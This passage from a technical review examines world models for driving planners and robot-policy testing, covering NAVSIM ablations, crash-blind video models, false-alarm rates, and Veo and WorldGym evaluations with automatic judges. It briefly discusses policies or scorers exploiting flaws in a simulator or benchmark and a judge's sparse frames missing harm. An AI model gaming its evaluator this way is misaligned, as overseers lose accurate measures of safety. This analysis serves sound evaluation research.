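The table also includes RFWorld, which scores candidate paths without a rollout (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026, *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*). Each pair of figures compares a version without the world model or predicted future to the full version used in the ablation.

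| System | Test | Total score | Collision term | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoTE | NAVSIM v1 | 83.2 → 85.6 | 97.1 → 98.0 | 18.7 ms (L20) |
| RFWorld | NAVSIM v1 | 88.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 99.0 | 37.5 ms (RTX 3090) |
| ForeSight | NAVSIM v1 | 86.8 → 89.3 | 97.8 → 98.8 | 900 ms (H100) |
| ActWorld-JEPA | NAVSIM v1 | 87.1 → 94.1 | 96.5 → 99.0 | 47 ms (RTX 4090) |
| DriveFuture | NAVSIM v2, hard scenes | 30.9 → 34.6 | 81.8 → 82.3 | – |

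The totals rise in every row, but the gains in the collision term are smaller, and some have little to do with prediction. In ForeSight, giving the planner the generated frames alone raised the total by 0.3 and left the collision term unchanged at 97.8. The rest of the gain came after Zhang and colleagues added network components that select and organise information from the frames. They did not test all of these components without the video, so the video's own contribution is unclear. ForeSight is also slow. Each decision takes 900 milliseconds, about 870 of them for the video model, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 12.5 metres in that time.

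ActWorld-JEPA has the largest gain, but it starts from a weak baseline. It builds on the iPad planner, whose published total is 91.7, well above the 87.1 at which the ablation starts. iPad's published collision term is 99.2, slightly better than the finished ActWorld-JEPA's 99.0. Song and colleagues also tuned the final selection step using feedback from the test set, so ActWorld-JEPA's total of 94.1 is an optimistic estimate for new scenes.

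ActWorld-JEPA caps how much a predicted future can change a path's score. If iPad scores one path above the others by more than twice that cap, no prediction can change the choice. This protects a good planner from a bad world model, but it would also let through a bad path that iPad scores far above the others. Song and colleagues train the predicted futures against what happened after the recorded path. No such record exists for the other candidates, so training never directly tests the model's predictions for paths the human driver didn't take.

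### Scoring paths without a rollout

Wang, Zhang and Liu argue that a planner needs only enough information about the future to compare candidate paths, not a full predicted scene for each one. A separate rollout for every path also multiplies the computation by the number of paths and time steps, and errors accumulate within each rollout.

RFWorld processes the current scene once and stores the result as a grid of features shared by all candidate paths. During training, an additional network reconstructs maps of the scene at eight future moments from this grid, which forces the grid to include information about where other road users are going. RFWorld drops this network at run time. To score a candidate path, it looks up the features at and around each point on the path and combines them.

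Training on future maps is essential. Adding the shared-memory network without it lowered the total from 88.9 to 88.4 and the collision term from 98.7 to 98.5. Training on future maps alone raised the total to 89.4, and using both raised it to 90.5. However, the collision term rose by only 0.3 overall, which is as large as the chance variation that Dauner and colleagues found for TransFuser.

Wang, Zhang and Liu also ran WoTE on the same graphics processor as RFWorld. With 256 paths, the two took nearly the same time, 37.0 milliseconds for WoTE and 35.1 for RFWorld. With 1,024 paths, WoTE took 49.2 milliseconds and RFWorld 37.5. RFWorld's collision term was also higher, at 99.0 against 98.4. But the systems differ in more than the rollout. For example, RFWorld also uses earlier laser measurements, so the comparison shows that a planner can do well without rollouts, but not that removing them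 caused the improvement.

WoTE's collision term barely changed as the number of candidate paths grew from 256 to 1,024, whereas some other planners got worse as they searched through thousands of action sequences. WoTE's candidates all derive from human driving, and it does not generate new ones around the best-scoring paths, so it is less likely to come across paths that the model scores wrongly.

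NAVSIM is also an unusually favourable test for RFWorld's approach. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a single forecast of the traffic is valid for every candidate. On a real road, a van may slow down if the car merges ahead of it and keep its speed if the car waits. A shared forecast would have to include both possibilities and match each to the right path. ActWorld-JEPA provides some evidence that separate forecasts help even in NAVSIM. Sharing one predicted future among all its candidates lowered its total score from 94.1 to 92.0, though the collision term fell only from 99.0 to 98.7.

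### Learning the benchmark's own rules

WoTE and RFWorld train their risk scorers on labels from the same kind of rule-based calculation that NAVSIM uses to grade the planners. This is a reasonable way to label paths that nobody drove, but it means that a higher NAVSIM score partly reflects how well the scorer has learned to predict the benchmark's formula, including its omissions.

NAVSIM does not count a collision as the car's fault if another vehicle hits it from behind. If the car brakes sharply in front of a van following closely, the replayed van drives into it without braking, but the collision term stays at 1. A scorer trained on this label learns to give the manoeuvre no collision penalty. Replay can also make a path look too dangerous, for example when a driver would have slowed down to let the car merge but the replayed vehicle drives on.

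Good candidates can also make the scorer look better than it is, because NAVSIM grades only the path the planner selects. If 240 of 256 candidates are safe, even a scorer that chooses at random will avoid a collision about 94% of the time. None of these ablations measures the scorer's recall, which one would need to know before using it to check another planner's paths.

Dauner and colleagues tested whether NAVSIM's score predicts closed-loop performance. They ran 151 planners in nuPlan on 396 scenes and found that the score tracked closed-loop results better than the traditional measure, which is based on distance from the human driver's path. Replacing the replayed traffic with vehicles that react made little difference. These findings support using NAVSIM to compare planners in general, but Dauner and colleagues warn that a high score does not always mean good closed-loop driving.

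### Harder scenes and closed-loop tests

NAVSIM v2 adds scoring terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, along with a difficult set of scenes called navhard. Each navhard test has two stages. The planner first chooses a path in a real scene, then plans again from synthetic images of positions near the end of that path. The benchmark gives more weight to the positions closest to where the car ended up, then multiplies the scores of the two stages. A path that avoids an immediate collision but leaves the car badly placed can therefore lose points in the second stage.

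Planners fail more often on navhard than on the ordinary scenes of NAVSIM v2. ActWorld-JEPA's collision term, where higher is better, is 98.7 on the ordinary scenes, but 95.8 in navhard's first stage and 86.7 in its second, which tests situations that follow from the planner's own choices. Its total on navhard is five points higher than that of Drive-JEPA, a related planner that does not predict a future for each path, but Drive-JEPA has the better collision term in the second stage, at 87.8.

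DriveFuture's ablation also uses navhard. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, with compliance rising from 72.6 to 78.8, while the collision term rose by only 0.5. The ablation's total score of 34.6 is far below the 55.5 that Hong and colleagues report as their main result. The full system adds a scorer from another project, which the ablation leaves out, so the predicted future explains only a small part of the main result.

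The follow-up scenes in navhard are prepared in advance, so the planner's actions still do not change the traffic as they would on a road. Bench2Drive runs in a true closed loop in the hand-built simulator CARLA, so small errors can accumulate over a drive. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation, and a route counts as a success only if the planner gets a perfect driving score.

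Li and colleagues added WoTE's path scoring to TCP, an existing planner. TCP succeeded on 66 routes (30.0%) without the scoring and 69 (31.4%) with it. RFWorld also succeeded on 69. A difference of three routes is too small to rule out chance, and the success rates don't show how many of the failures were collisions. CARLA's artificial images may make the task harder for reasons unrelated to prediction, but the large gains in NAVSIM clearly did not carry over to CARLA.

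HUGSIM, a newer simulator, reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from camera recordings to provide realistic images in a closed loop. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses it to test planners trained only on NAVSIM, with surrounding vehicles that react to the car. Running WoTE and RFWorld in HUGSIM, with and without their predicted futures, would test how much those predictions help much more directly than another overall NAVSIM score.

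## Driving models that fail to predict collisions

NAVSIM contains few emergencies, so a planner can score well on it even if its world model never predicts a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) tested driving models on the last moments before 100 real accidents and counted how often each model predicted the collision. Two well-known models missed about nine out of ten collisions, even half a second before impact.

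### How safe recordings hide danger

Most driving models learn from recordings such as nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM. These contain some risky moments, but almost none that end in a crash, because the drivers who collect the data usually brake or steer in time. A model trained on them learns what follows a dangerous situation almost entirely from cases where the driver avoided a crash. The Wisconsin team calls this survivorship bias.

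Suppose a van pulls out in front of the car in 1,000 recordings, and the driver brakes every time. A model could learn from them that vans pulling out are harmless, although they are harmless only because the driver brakes. A run-time check has to predict what happens if the car keeps going, but the recordings contain no example of that, and more recordings from equally careful drivers would not add one. Someone could also hide a hazard by deliberately manipulating the training data, which Wang and colleagues list among the risks to world models.

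### One hundred accidents

Both models in the test generate video. Vista (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was trained on 1,740 hours of driving from around the world. GEM (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2024) can also control other objects in the scene.

The Wisconsin team selected videos from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos, in which the camera car was involved in the accident. They started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before each impact. The models received a single camera frame and the path the car went on to drive, but no information about how other road users would move. The team then labelled each generated video by hand as a collision or no collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

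Starting half a second before impact, Vista predicted the collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. Both did worse when they started earlier. The team's own model, which had trained on accidents, reached 86%. With 100 scenes, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is 78% to 91%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

Two seconds before a crash, predicting a safe ending may be reasonable because somebody could still brake. That prediction is harder to justify at half a second, especially since the models were given the car's actual path. But the comparison has other weaknesses. Gao and colleagues say a model needs three consecutive frames to work out the position, velocity and acceleration of other vehicles. Vista can use three frames but was given only one here. The new model was also given one, but it had been trained that way. It had also been trained on other MM-AU videos, so familiarity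 with this kind of footage may explain some of its lead. Testing a version trained only on MM-AU's calm clips would show how much, but the team compared its model only with Vista and GEM.

The half-second result is more useful as a diagnosis than as a warning. Half a second before impact, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour is 7 metres from the point of impact. Even if it immediately braked hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 33 kilometres per hour.

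### How the collisions disappear

The team sorted the collision-free videos from half a second before impact into four groups:

- **Camera car departs:** it leaves the path that the model received as input, for example by slowing or stopping.
- **Gap never closes:** the other road user moves in step with the camera car, or the whole scene freezes.
- **Other road user avoids it:** that road user changes speed or direction.
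- **Other road user vanishes:** it fades out of the video.

The most common failure for both Vista and GEM was that the camera car left its path. This failure and gaps that never close together accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In one accident, a van crossed the camera car's path and the two collided. In Vista's prediction the van vanished, while in GEM's the camera car stopped.

GEM's error is the more damaging one for an action check. Suppose a planner is choosing between driving on and braking. It uses the model to predict the result of driving on, but the model generates a video in which the car brakes. The risk scorer correctly finds no collision in that video, so the check passes driving on as safe when it has actually evaluated braking. This can happen even if the video is realistic and the scorer is perfect.

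Training on recordings of careful drivers makes this error more likely. When a van appears close ahead in these recordings, the path nearly always shows the car slowing down. A model can therefore predict well in training by inferring the car's motion from the scene and making little use of the path.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) had already found that Vista did not follow a path that led off the road. The paper also measured how well models follow ordinary paths, by estimating the car's path from generated videos of 540 scenes and comparing it with the path given to the model. The average difference was 1.89 for Vista and 0.86 for the paper's own model, also called ReSim. It was 0.58 for real videos, which reflects the error of the measurement itself.

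A run-time check could use the same measurement to reject any video in which the car strays from its candidate path. This resembles the round-trip check that reads actions back from predicted states. The run-time check would catch a video in which the camera car brakes without a command to do so, but not one in which a van vanishes.

In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) also found independent evidence of vanishing vehicles. They used the CARLA simulator to replay the same traffic while the camera car moved differently. In one example, a vehicle ahead cut in, but Vista removed it from the video and another model, DrivingWorld, left it in its original lane.

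However, in their main cases, a car emerges from a side street and is not visible in the input frames. No model could infer from those frames that this car was coming, so failing to predict it is not survivorship bias. Training on accident videos could at most teach a model that a blind junction carries some risk, and a single predicted video cannot represent that risk.

### Training on accidents and on bad driving

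The Wisconsin team calls its repaired model the neutral world model. Like Vista, it starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video model. Its training set has 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, 6,194 of which show a crash. After the team repeated clips with turns to balance the data, crashes made up 41% of the training samples.

The second part of the repair changes how training counts errors. Other road users often fill only a small part of the image and so count for little in an average error. The team therefore gave extra weight to the places where they appear. Apart from a factor for the noise level, the training loss is:

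loss = Σ (1 + *b*) × (predicted − true)²

The sum runs over all positions in the video's latent states. The weight *b* is high where a box around a road user covers the position. Every other position has a weight of about 1, so the model still has to learn the background.

The team tested the effect of this extra weight in a different task, where the model was given another road user's future positions and had to draw it there. The weight helped, particularly with pedestrians, but the test does not show how much it contributed to the 86%, which the model reached without being given future positions.

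Yang and colleagues added simulated bad driving, instead of real accidents, to ReSim's training data. They recorded 88,000 clips in CARLA, about half of them hazardous. In the hazardous clips, an expert program drives for one second, and then another program takes over for four. The second program may turn sharply, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the vehicle ahead. They trained ReSim on these clips together with 85,000 from NAVSIM and 4 million from online driving videos.

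CARLA and the accident videos fill different gaps in the training data. CARLA can show the result of almost any path the camera car might take, which should teach a model to predict what happens on a dangerous path instead of changing it to a safer one. But its images are artificial, and its other road users behave as programmed. The accident videos show real collisions, though only along the path each car happened to take.

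### Choosing between two paths

Both teams then tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. In the Wisconsin system, an object detector finds road users in the generated video and estimates how close they come to the car. The system combines a time margin, progress and comfort using the NAVSIM score's weights, then multiplies the result by a safety gate.

The gate is 1 if nobody comes within half a metre during the four-second video. Otherwise it is 0.5 × *t*/4, where *t* is the time in seconds when somebody first comes that close. In one scene with a pedestrian dummy, the neutral model predicted this in the fifth of 25 frames, at *t* = 0.67, which makes the gate 0.08. Driving on scored 0.06 and braking 0.98, compared with 0.75 and 0.59 using Vista's videos.

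The reward calculates progress from the candidate path, not from the video. If the model wrongly shows the car braking, the dangerous candidate can get the safety score of braking and the progress score of driving on. It may then outscore a candidate that actually brakes.

The Wisconsin team used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving policies proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on 300 scenes and scored risk with a network trained on CARLA's penalties. The last column of the table is an estimate from the average scores.

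| Model used to choose | Scenes | Average score | Score of a perfect choice | Better path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 200 | 0.637 | 0.959 | 58–66% |
| Neutral world model | 200 | 0.783 | 0.959 | 77–82% |
| Vista | 300 | 0.592 | 0.942 | 63% |
| ReSim without simulated data | 300 | 0.697 | 0.942 | 74% |
| ReSim | 300 | 0.741 | 0.942 | 79% |

The results of the two tests agree closely. Vista is only somewhat better than chance, and the repaired models still choose the failing path in about one scene in five. In the second test, averaging the two paths scored 0.668, better than choosing between them with Vista. But Yang and colleagues used Vista's own reward in that test, which measures the model's uncertainty, so the result does not measure the quality of its videos alone.

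The best evidence that dangerous examples help is the comparison between the two versions of ReSim. Adding the simulated data raised the score by 0.044, or about 14 more correct choices in 300 scenes. This gain is much smaller than the jump in predicted collisions from 9% to 86% might suggest. One reason could be that NAVSIM also fails a path for leaving the road. The Wisconsin reward does not check for this, so even perfect predictions of other road users would not prevent such mistakes.

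### Six trials with a pedestrian dummy

The Wisconsin team also recorded real driving in a research van with a human driver. In six trials, someone pulled a dummy on a cart across the van's path, from in front of or behind a parked vehicle. The team later applied the models to ten frames from each trial. Five came from before the crossing, when continuing to drive was correct, and five from when the driver was already braking for the dummy.

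In the braking frames, the neutral model chose to brake in all 30 cases, while Vista did so in 9 (30%). Before the crossing, Vista was right every time and the neutral model was right in 27 of 30 cases. The neutral model's three errors were all in the last frame before the dummy moved, when it chose to brake too early, which is safer than failing to brake.

These results are encouraging because neither model had trained on any footage from the van, but the van moved at only about 2 to 4 metres per second (7 to 14 kilometres per hour). The 30 braking frames also come from just six crossings, so they amount to far fewer than 30 independent tests. The human had already responded in those frames, so the trials do not show that the model would have reacted sooner. The model also takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, which is too slow to control the van.

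### How many alarms would be real

A model that predicts more collisions may also predict collisions that do not happen. The neutral model predicted false collisions in 8% of 50 calm clips from MM-AU, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. Because dangerous moments are rare, even these low rates can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose that one moment in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 moments, 100 are dangerous, and a check with a recall of 86% flags 86 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 8%, it also flags 7,992 of the 99,900 safe moments. The share of alarms that are real is:

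86 / (86 + 7,992) = 1.1%

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, there are 999 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real rises to 7.9%. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, and confirming a rate that low would take thousands of safe clips.

If the system checks once a second, one dangerous moment per 1,000 checks means about one every 17 minutes, which is probably too many for ordinary driving. Even so, an hour's drive would include about 290 false alarms at the 8% rate and 36 at the 1% rate. Passengers would not accept a car that braked hard each time.

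The real rate could be higher, because the calm clips from MM-AU come from before anything goes wrong. A harder test would use near misses, where a car passes very close but does not hit anything. The neutral model's training may not have prepared it for these. Most of its risky clips end in a crash, and its calm clips contain little danger, so it could learn the opposite bias, that danger usually ends in a collision.

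The dashcam company Nexar has developed a system that addresses this problem. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) noted that earlier collision predictors raised many false alarms over accidents that did not involve the camera car. To build the second version, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Beep*, ran the first version on millions of recorded drives and had people review the clips it rated as risky. They used its confident false alarms as training examples of safe driving, and the new dataset also includes 34,900 cases of hard braking. The false-alarm rate fell from 10.9% to 4.6% on one test. On another test, with rare types of accident, the second version flagged 91.3% of events before they happened, on average 1.3 seconds ahead.

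This system takes about 35 milliseconds per prediction, which is fast enough for a car. But it gives one risk score for the whole scene and doesn't predict whether braking or steering would remove the danger. If one moment in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

### Repeated alarms and milder responses

A system can reduce false alarms by acting only when several checks in a row predict a collision. The table is based on the assumptions of an 8% false-alarm rate, one dangerous moment in 1,000, and independent errors in successive checks.

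| Rule for acting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 86% | 8% | 1% |
| Two in a row | 74% | 0.64% | 10% |
| Three in a row | 64% | 0.05% | 55% |

The real improvement would be smaller. If the model mistakes a parked van for one pulling out, it will probably make the same mistake half a second later, and if every error repeats, waiting achieves nothing. At two checks per second, waiting for a third alarm also adds a one-second delay, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres. The first alarm would therefore have to come well before the half-second point at which the neutral model reached 86%.

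False alarms are also harder to avoid in earlier predictions. In *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025), a stricter limit on false alarms reduced performance much more for predictions made 1.0 to 1.5 seconds before the accident than for those made within the last half second.

The car could also match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm, it could ease off the accelerator and check again, braking hard only if the danger persisted or grew. A false alarm would then slow the car slightly instead of causing an emergency stop, and easing off early would leave more time for the next check. If the model generated several videos per candidate instead of one, the response could depend on how many show a collision, but this is not yet practical because each video takes 23 seconds to generate.

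Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, tested a graded response in a system that warns human drivers. The system can stay silent, alert the driver or "observe", which delays the warning and changes which frames it examines next. Treating "observe" as a separate option helped only slightly. Average precision, which measures how well the system ranks dangerous moments above safe ones, was 0.184 with the separate option, 0.179 when they merged "observe" with "alert" and 0.175 when they merged it with "silent".

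The complete system warned at some point in 88% of the videos with an accident, but only 19% of the moments it flagged called for a warning. Some of the others were early warnings of a real accident. Still, about two-thirds of the test videos contain an accident, so the 19% figure would be far lower on an ordinary road.

### Accidents that nobody has filmed

The neutral model learned from dashcam accidents, and the 100 test scenes come from the same collection. The 86% therefore applies to kinds of accident that people have already filmed. It might be much lower for a load falling from a bridge, or for another hazard with few or no examples in the training data. The model also uses a single front camera, so it cannot anticipate a vehicle approaching from the side until it comes into view.

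Deliberately collecting rare cases helps, but some remain difficult. Goldshmidt and colleagues searched Nexar's recordings for animals on the road, among other rare events. Their system's advance detection of animal incidents rose from 66% to 79%, still the lowest rate of the ten categories they tested. They attribute part of the remaining gap to animals that enter the road too late for any warning.

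The neutral model can also generate conflicts that never happened, if an engineer specifies how another road user should move. In 158 nuScenes scenes, the team altered the paths of vehicles and pedestrians, sometimes putting them on a collision course. Vehicles in the generated videos moved sideways by about 96% of the specified distance, and pedestrians by about 84%. The method could supply test footage of accidents that were never filmed, but only those an engineer thinks to specify.

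## Testing robot policies in video models

A video model that takes 23 seconds to generate a clip is too slow to control a van but fast enough to test a robot policy before release. A policy that follows written instructions may have to handle any combination of objects, rooms and requests, and trying even a few hundred of these on real robots can take weeks. Trials of dangerous situations can also break the robot or injure someone. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team ran policies for a two-armed robot inside Veo, the company's video generator, and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on hardware (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, December 2025).

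### How a policy runs inside Veo

Veo 2 normally turns a text description into a video. It starts from random noise in a compressed latent space and removes the noise step by step. A version trained further on robot recordings takes the current image and a series of future robot poses and predicts what the cameras would see as the robot moves through them.

The robot has four cameras, one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The team tiles the four images into a single picture, and Veo predicts all the views together. If an arm hides a cup from the overhead camera, a wrist camera may still show it.

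The test runs in closed loop:

1. The policy receives the four starting images and an instruction, and outputs a chunk of commands that covers one second.
2. Veo predicts the frames that follow from those commands.
3. The policy receives the predicted images and outputs its next commands. This continues until the video is eight seconds long.
4. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

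Only the starting images are real, so any error in Veo's frames also affects what the policy does next.

For tests in new scenes, the starting images are partly artificial. An image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, changes the overhead picture to match a written description, for example by adding a pink brush. A second fine-tuned version of Veo 2 then generates the other three views from the edited picture. This takes far less work than modeling the brush in a hand-built simulator, but the wrist cameras' views of the brush are predictions even before the robot moves.

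### Ranking policies and predicting success rates

The team tested eight versions of its policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions misspelled or in Spanish. If each policy tried each combination once on a real robot, a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Even the real trials could therefore rank two similar policies in the wrong order.

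Two measures compare predicted success rates with real ones. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the two sets of rates lie on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures errors in how the predictions rank the policies. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the predictions put in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. If three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time and the predictions swap the first two, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the MMRV is about 0.07.

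Both measures can be perfect even when the predicted rates are wrong. If the predictions for these policies were 40%, 35% and 20%, half the true rates, the correlation would still be 1 and the MMRV 0.

Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. It is therefore useful for choosing which policy to develop further, but not for deciding whether a policy is reliable enough to release.

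The team also tested whether Veo can predict how unfamiliar scenes affect a policy's performance. It evaluated its best policy in scenes edited in one of four ways: adding a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. It then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. Veo predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more and the new object most. The hardware trials supported this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. Predicted success was again too low.

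These figures are encouraging, but a correlation of 0.86 over so few conditions could well arise by chance. An MMRV of 0.06 also allows for a ranking mistake, because swapping two of the four conditions would produce that value if their real success rates differed by 12 points. When the team compared five policies within each condition, the predictions worked best for backgrounds and toys. The policies were harder to compare on new objects because all of them did badly.

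The videos also showed why policies failed. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, the best policy reached for a more familiar object, a banana. A developer can respond by collecting more data with unfamiliar objects, even without knowing the exact failure rate.

### When predictions are too optimistic

Unlike Veo, which underestimated success rates, other video models have overestimated them. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained the first version of a system later called WorldGym. In one test, the world model had to predict what would happen in LIBERO, a hand-built simulator that stood in for the real world. The policy being tested, OpenVLA, had collected part of the world model's training data, so the model had been trained on its behaviour. The researchers then added random noise to OpenVLA's commands to create much worse policies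 that were unfamiliar to the model.

The final version, *WorldGym* by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, was compared with a real arm on 17 tasks, with ten trials per task. The results in the table come from Paper Notes' summary of *WorldGym*, and the table's first row is an average over four groups of tasks.

| Reality | Policy | Actual success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
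| LIBERO | OpenVLA, slight noise | 9% | 50% |
| LIBERO | OpenVLA, moderate noise | 6% | 28% |
| LIBERO | OpenVLA, strong noise | 0% | 12% |
| Real arm | OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |
| Real arm | Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| Real arm | RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the first version ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But it scored the slightly noisy policy above the original, which actually succeeded about seven times as often. This reversal may be chance, since the slightly noisy policy's predicted score has a standard error of 15 points. Even so, the predicted scores did not show a real gap of nearly 60 points.

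The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* similarly warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Picking the policy with the best simulated score is also a search, so it risks exploiting the model's flaws, just as planning does.

The results on the real arm are much better, with an average difference of 3.3 points. The correlation across individual tasks was 0.78. However, the test shows mainly that WorldGym can distinguish a good policy from two poor ones, because Octo and RT-1-X differ by 1.5 points in reality, which is well within chance for 170 trials each.

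*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* (2026) reports a larger test. Across eight policies and 4,188 rollouts, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-world results, which is strong evidence that the method can rank policies. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, a company study that used the same leaderboard, states that it tests ranking and not absolute success rates.

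### What 70% accuracy can and cannot do

*1X World Model* (2025) describes a video model that the robot maker 1X built for its humanoid robots. The model predicts four-second clips and has a learned score for how likely the robot's attempt is to succeed. 1X calls the accuracy of these success-or-failure predictions "alignment". It calculates that a model with 70% alignment picks the better of two policy versions 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points.

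This is plausible, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the model is wrong in 30% of cases, equally often for successes and failures. If a policy's real success rate is *s*, then:

predicted success = 0.7 × *s* + 0.3 × (1 − *s*) = 0.3 + 0.4 × *s*

A real gap of 15 percentage points in success rate between two policy versions shrinks to 6 in the video model, but the better version still ranks higher. Testing each version from about 230 independent starting scenes would then be enough to pick the better one 90% of the time.

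The same formula shows why such a model would measure rare harm poorly. If one policy causes harm in 1 of 1,000 attempts and another in 10 of 1,000, their predicted rates are 30.04% and 30.4%. Telling the two policies apart with the same 90% confidence would take more than 40,000 scenes per policy, and a slight difference in the model's error rates on the two policies could reverse their order.

1X found that recordings of its own policies' failed attempts were critical to the accuracy of its video model. Without them, the videos were too optimistic. Objects moved into positions where they were easier to grasp, or obstacles did not get in the way. The driving models trained only on drives without crashes had a similar problem. Failures staged by human operators did not help much, because they looked different from a policy's mistakes. When the training data included few air fryers, the model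 was also too pessimistic and showed the robot pulling the whole appliance off the counter instead of just its tray.

### Automatic judges add a second error

People scored every Veo rollout, which limits how many the team can run. WorldGym instead gives frames from the video to GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about images, and asks whether the robot completed the task. The result can now be wrong either because the video model shows the wrong outcome or because GPT-4o misreads the video.

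Quevedo and colleagues tested the judge on recordings whose outcome they knew. On real-robot recordings, it labelled 81% of the successes correctly and rarely labelled a failure as a success. Even with a perfect video model, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time would therefore score 57% with this judge. If the video model shows too many successes and the judge misses some of them, the two errors can cancel out in the average even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

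A judge's accuracy on real recordings may not carry over to generated videos, which contain events that never happen in reality. In WorldGym's videos, an orange vanished while the robot was handling it, and a stove turned red before the gripper had switched it on. A judge has to classify such a video as a success, a failure or no evidence.

The judge's instructions matter even more for safety. Because the videos are blurry, WorldGym prompts its judge, GPT-4o, to disregard the identity of objects when necessary, so a robot that puts any object in the basket may pass. This is reasonable for measuring whether a policy can grasp and place things, but a robot that picked up bleach instead of water would also pass.

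The judge may miss harm that occurs between the frames it receives. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran WorldGym's real-arm tasks with a newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, and followed WorldGym's released code in giving the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each rollout. If the gripper hits someone's hand at frame 10 and has moved away by frame 20, no judge can detect the collision from those images.

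Asking the judge several times helps with random mistakes. *World-Gymnast* (2026) collects five verdicts per rollout and uses the majority verdict. If each verdict misses a success 19% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority verdict misses a success 5% of the time. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, the rate stays at 19%. Repeated verdicts also don't help when the judge never receives the relevant frames.

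### Scoring actions before the robot moves

The same kind of model can also check actions at run time. *τ0-WM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy with a video simulator that predicts the result of a candidate action and scores its progress on the task. The simulator predicts the views of several cameras, unlike the latent safety filters for robot arms, which avoid generating images.

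At each decision, the policy proposes four candidate chunks of commands. The system adds noise to each one and measures how well the policy's own network can remove it. A candidate that fits what the policy has learned is easier to recover. If the best candidate passes a threshold on this test, the robot executes it without simulation. Otherwise, the simulator rolls out all four and picks the future with the most progress. The policy then uses that future to guide a new chunk of commands, which the robot executes.

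Zhou and colleagues tested this on a real robot, with 20 attempts per task and no retries:

| Method | Tissue into box | Pen into box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 55% | 30% | 43% |
| Consistency test | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Consistency test and simulator | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The full method succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts, compared with 17 for the first proposal. The gain is promising, but chance could explain it. Adding the simulator produced four more successes than the consistency test alone.

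Generating one chunk of commands takes about 220 milliseconds on an RTX 5090 graphics processor, or 180 with cached text. The paper doesn't report how long the simulator takes, so the total delay when the system uses it is unknown. It would be at least about 0.4 seconds, because the policy has to run both before and after the simulation.

τ0-WM scores progress, not harm, and its design would need several changes before it could work as a safety check. The consistency test lets a dangerous action through without simulation if the policy considers it normal. A rollout's score is its highest progress at any moment, so a robot that puts the tissue in the box and then knocks over a vase can score as well as one that stops in time. A safety filter scores the worst moment instead. Finally, the robot executes a chunk that the simulator has not rolled out. Simulating that last chunk too would be an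 obvious repair, at the cost of more delay.

The training data are a better example for safety work to follow. Zhou and colleagues trained the simulator on extra examples of failures and recoveries, and gave negative scores to the failed parts of a task.

### Looking for unsafe behaviour

The Gemini Robotics Team also used Veo to search for ways a robot could cause harm. The team generated pairs of edited scenes and instructions, then used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only those that met three conditions. The scene had to contain a hazard, the robot had to need both the image and the instruction to recognise it, and something had to be ambiguous, such as which of two bottles the user meant or where to put one down. Scenes could also include a person within the robot's reach.

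The team left out plainly dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device. A separate filter can refuse those without predicting anything. A rollout is useful when the instruction is harmless and the danger depends on how the policy carries it out.

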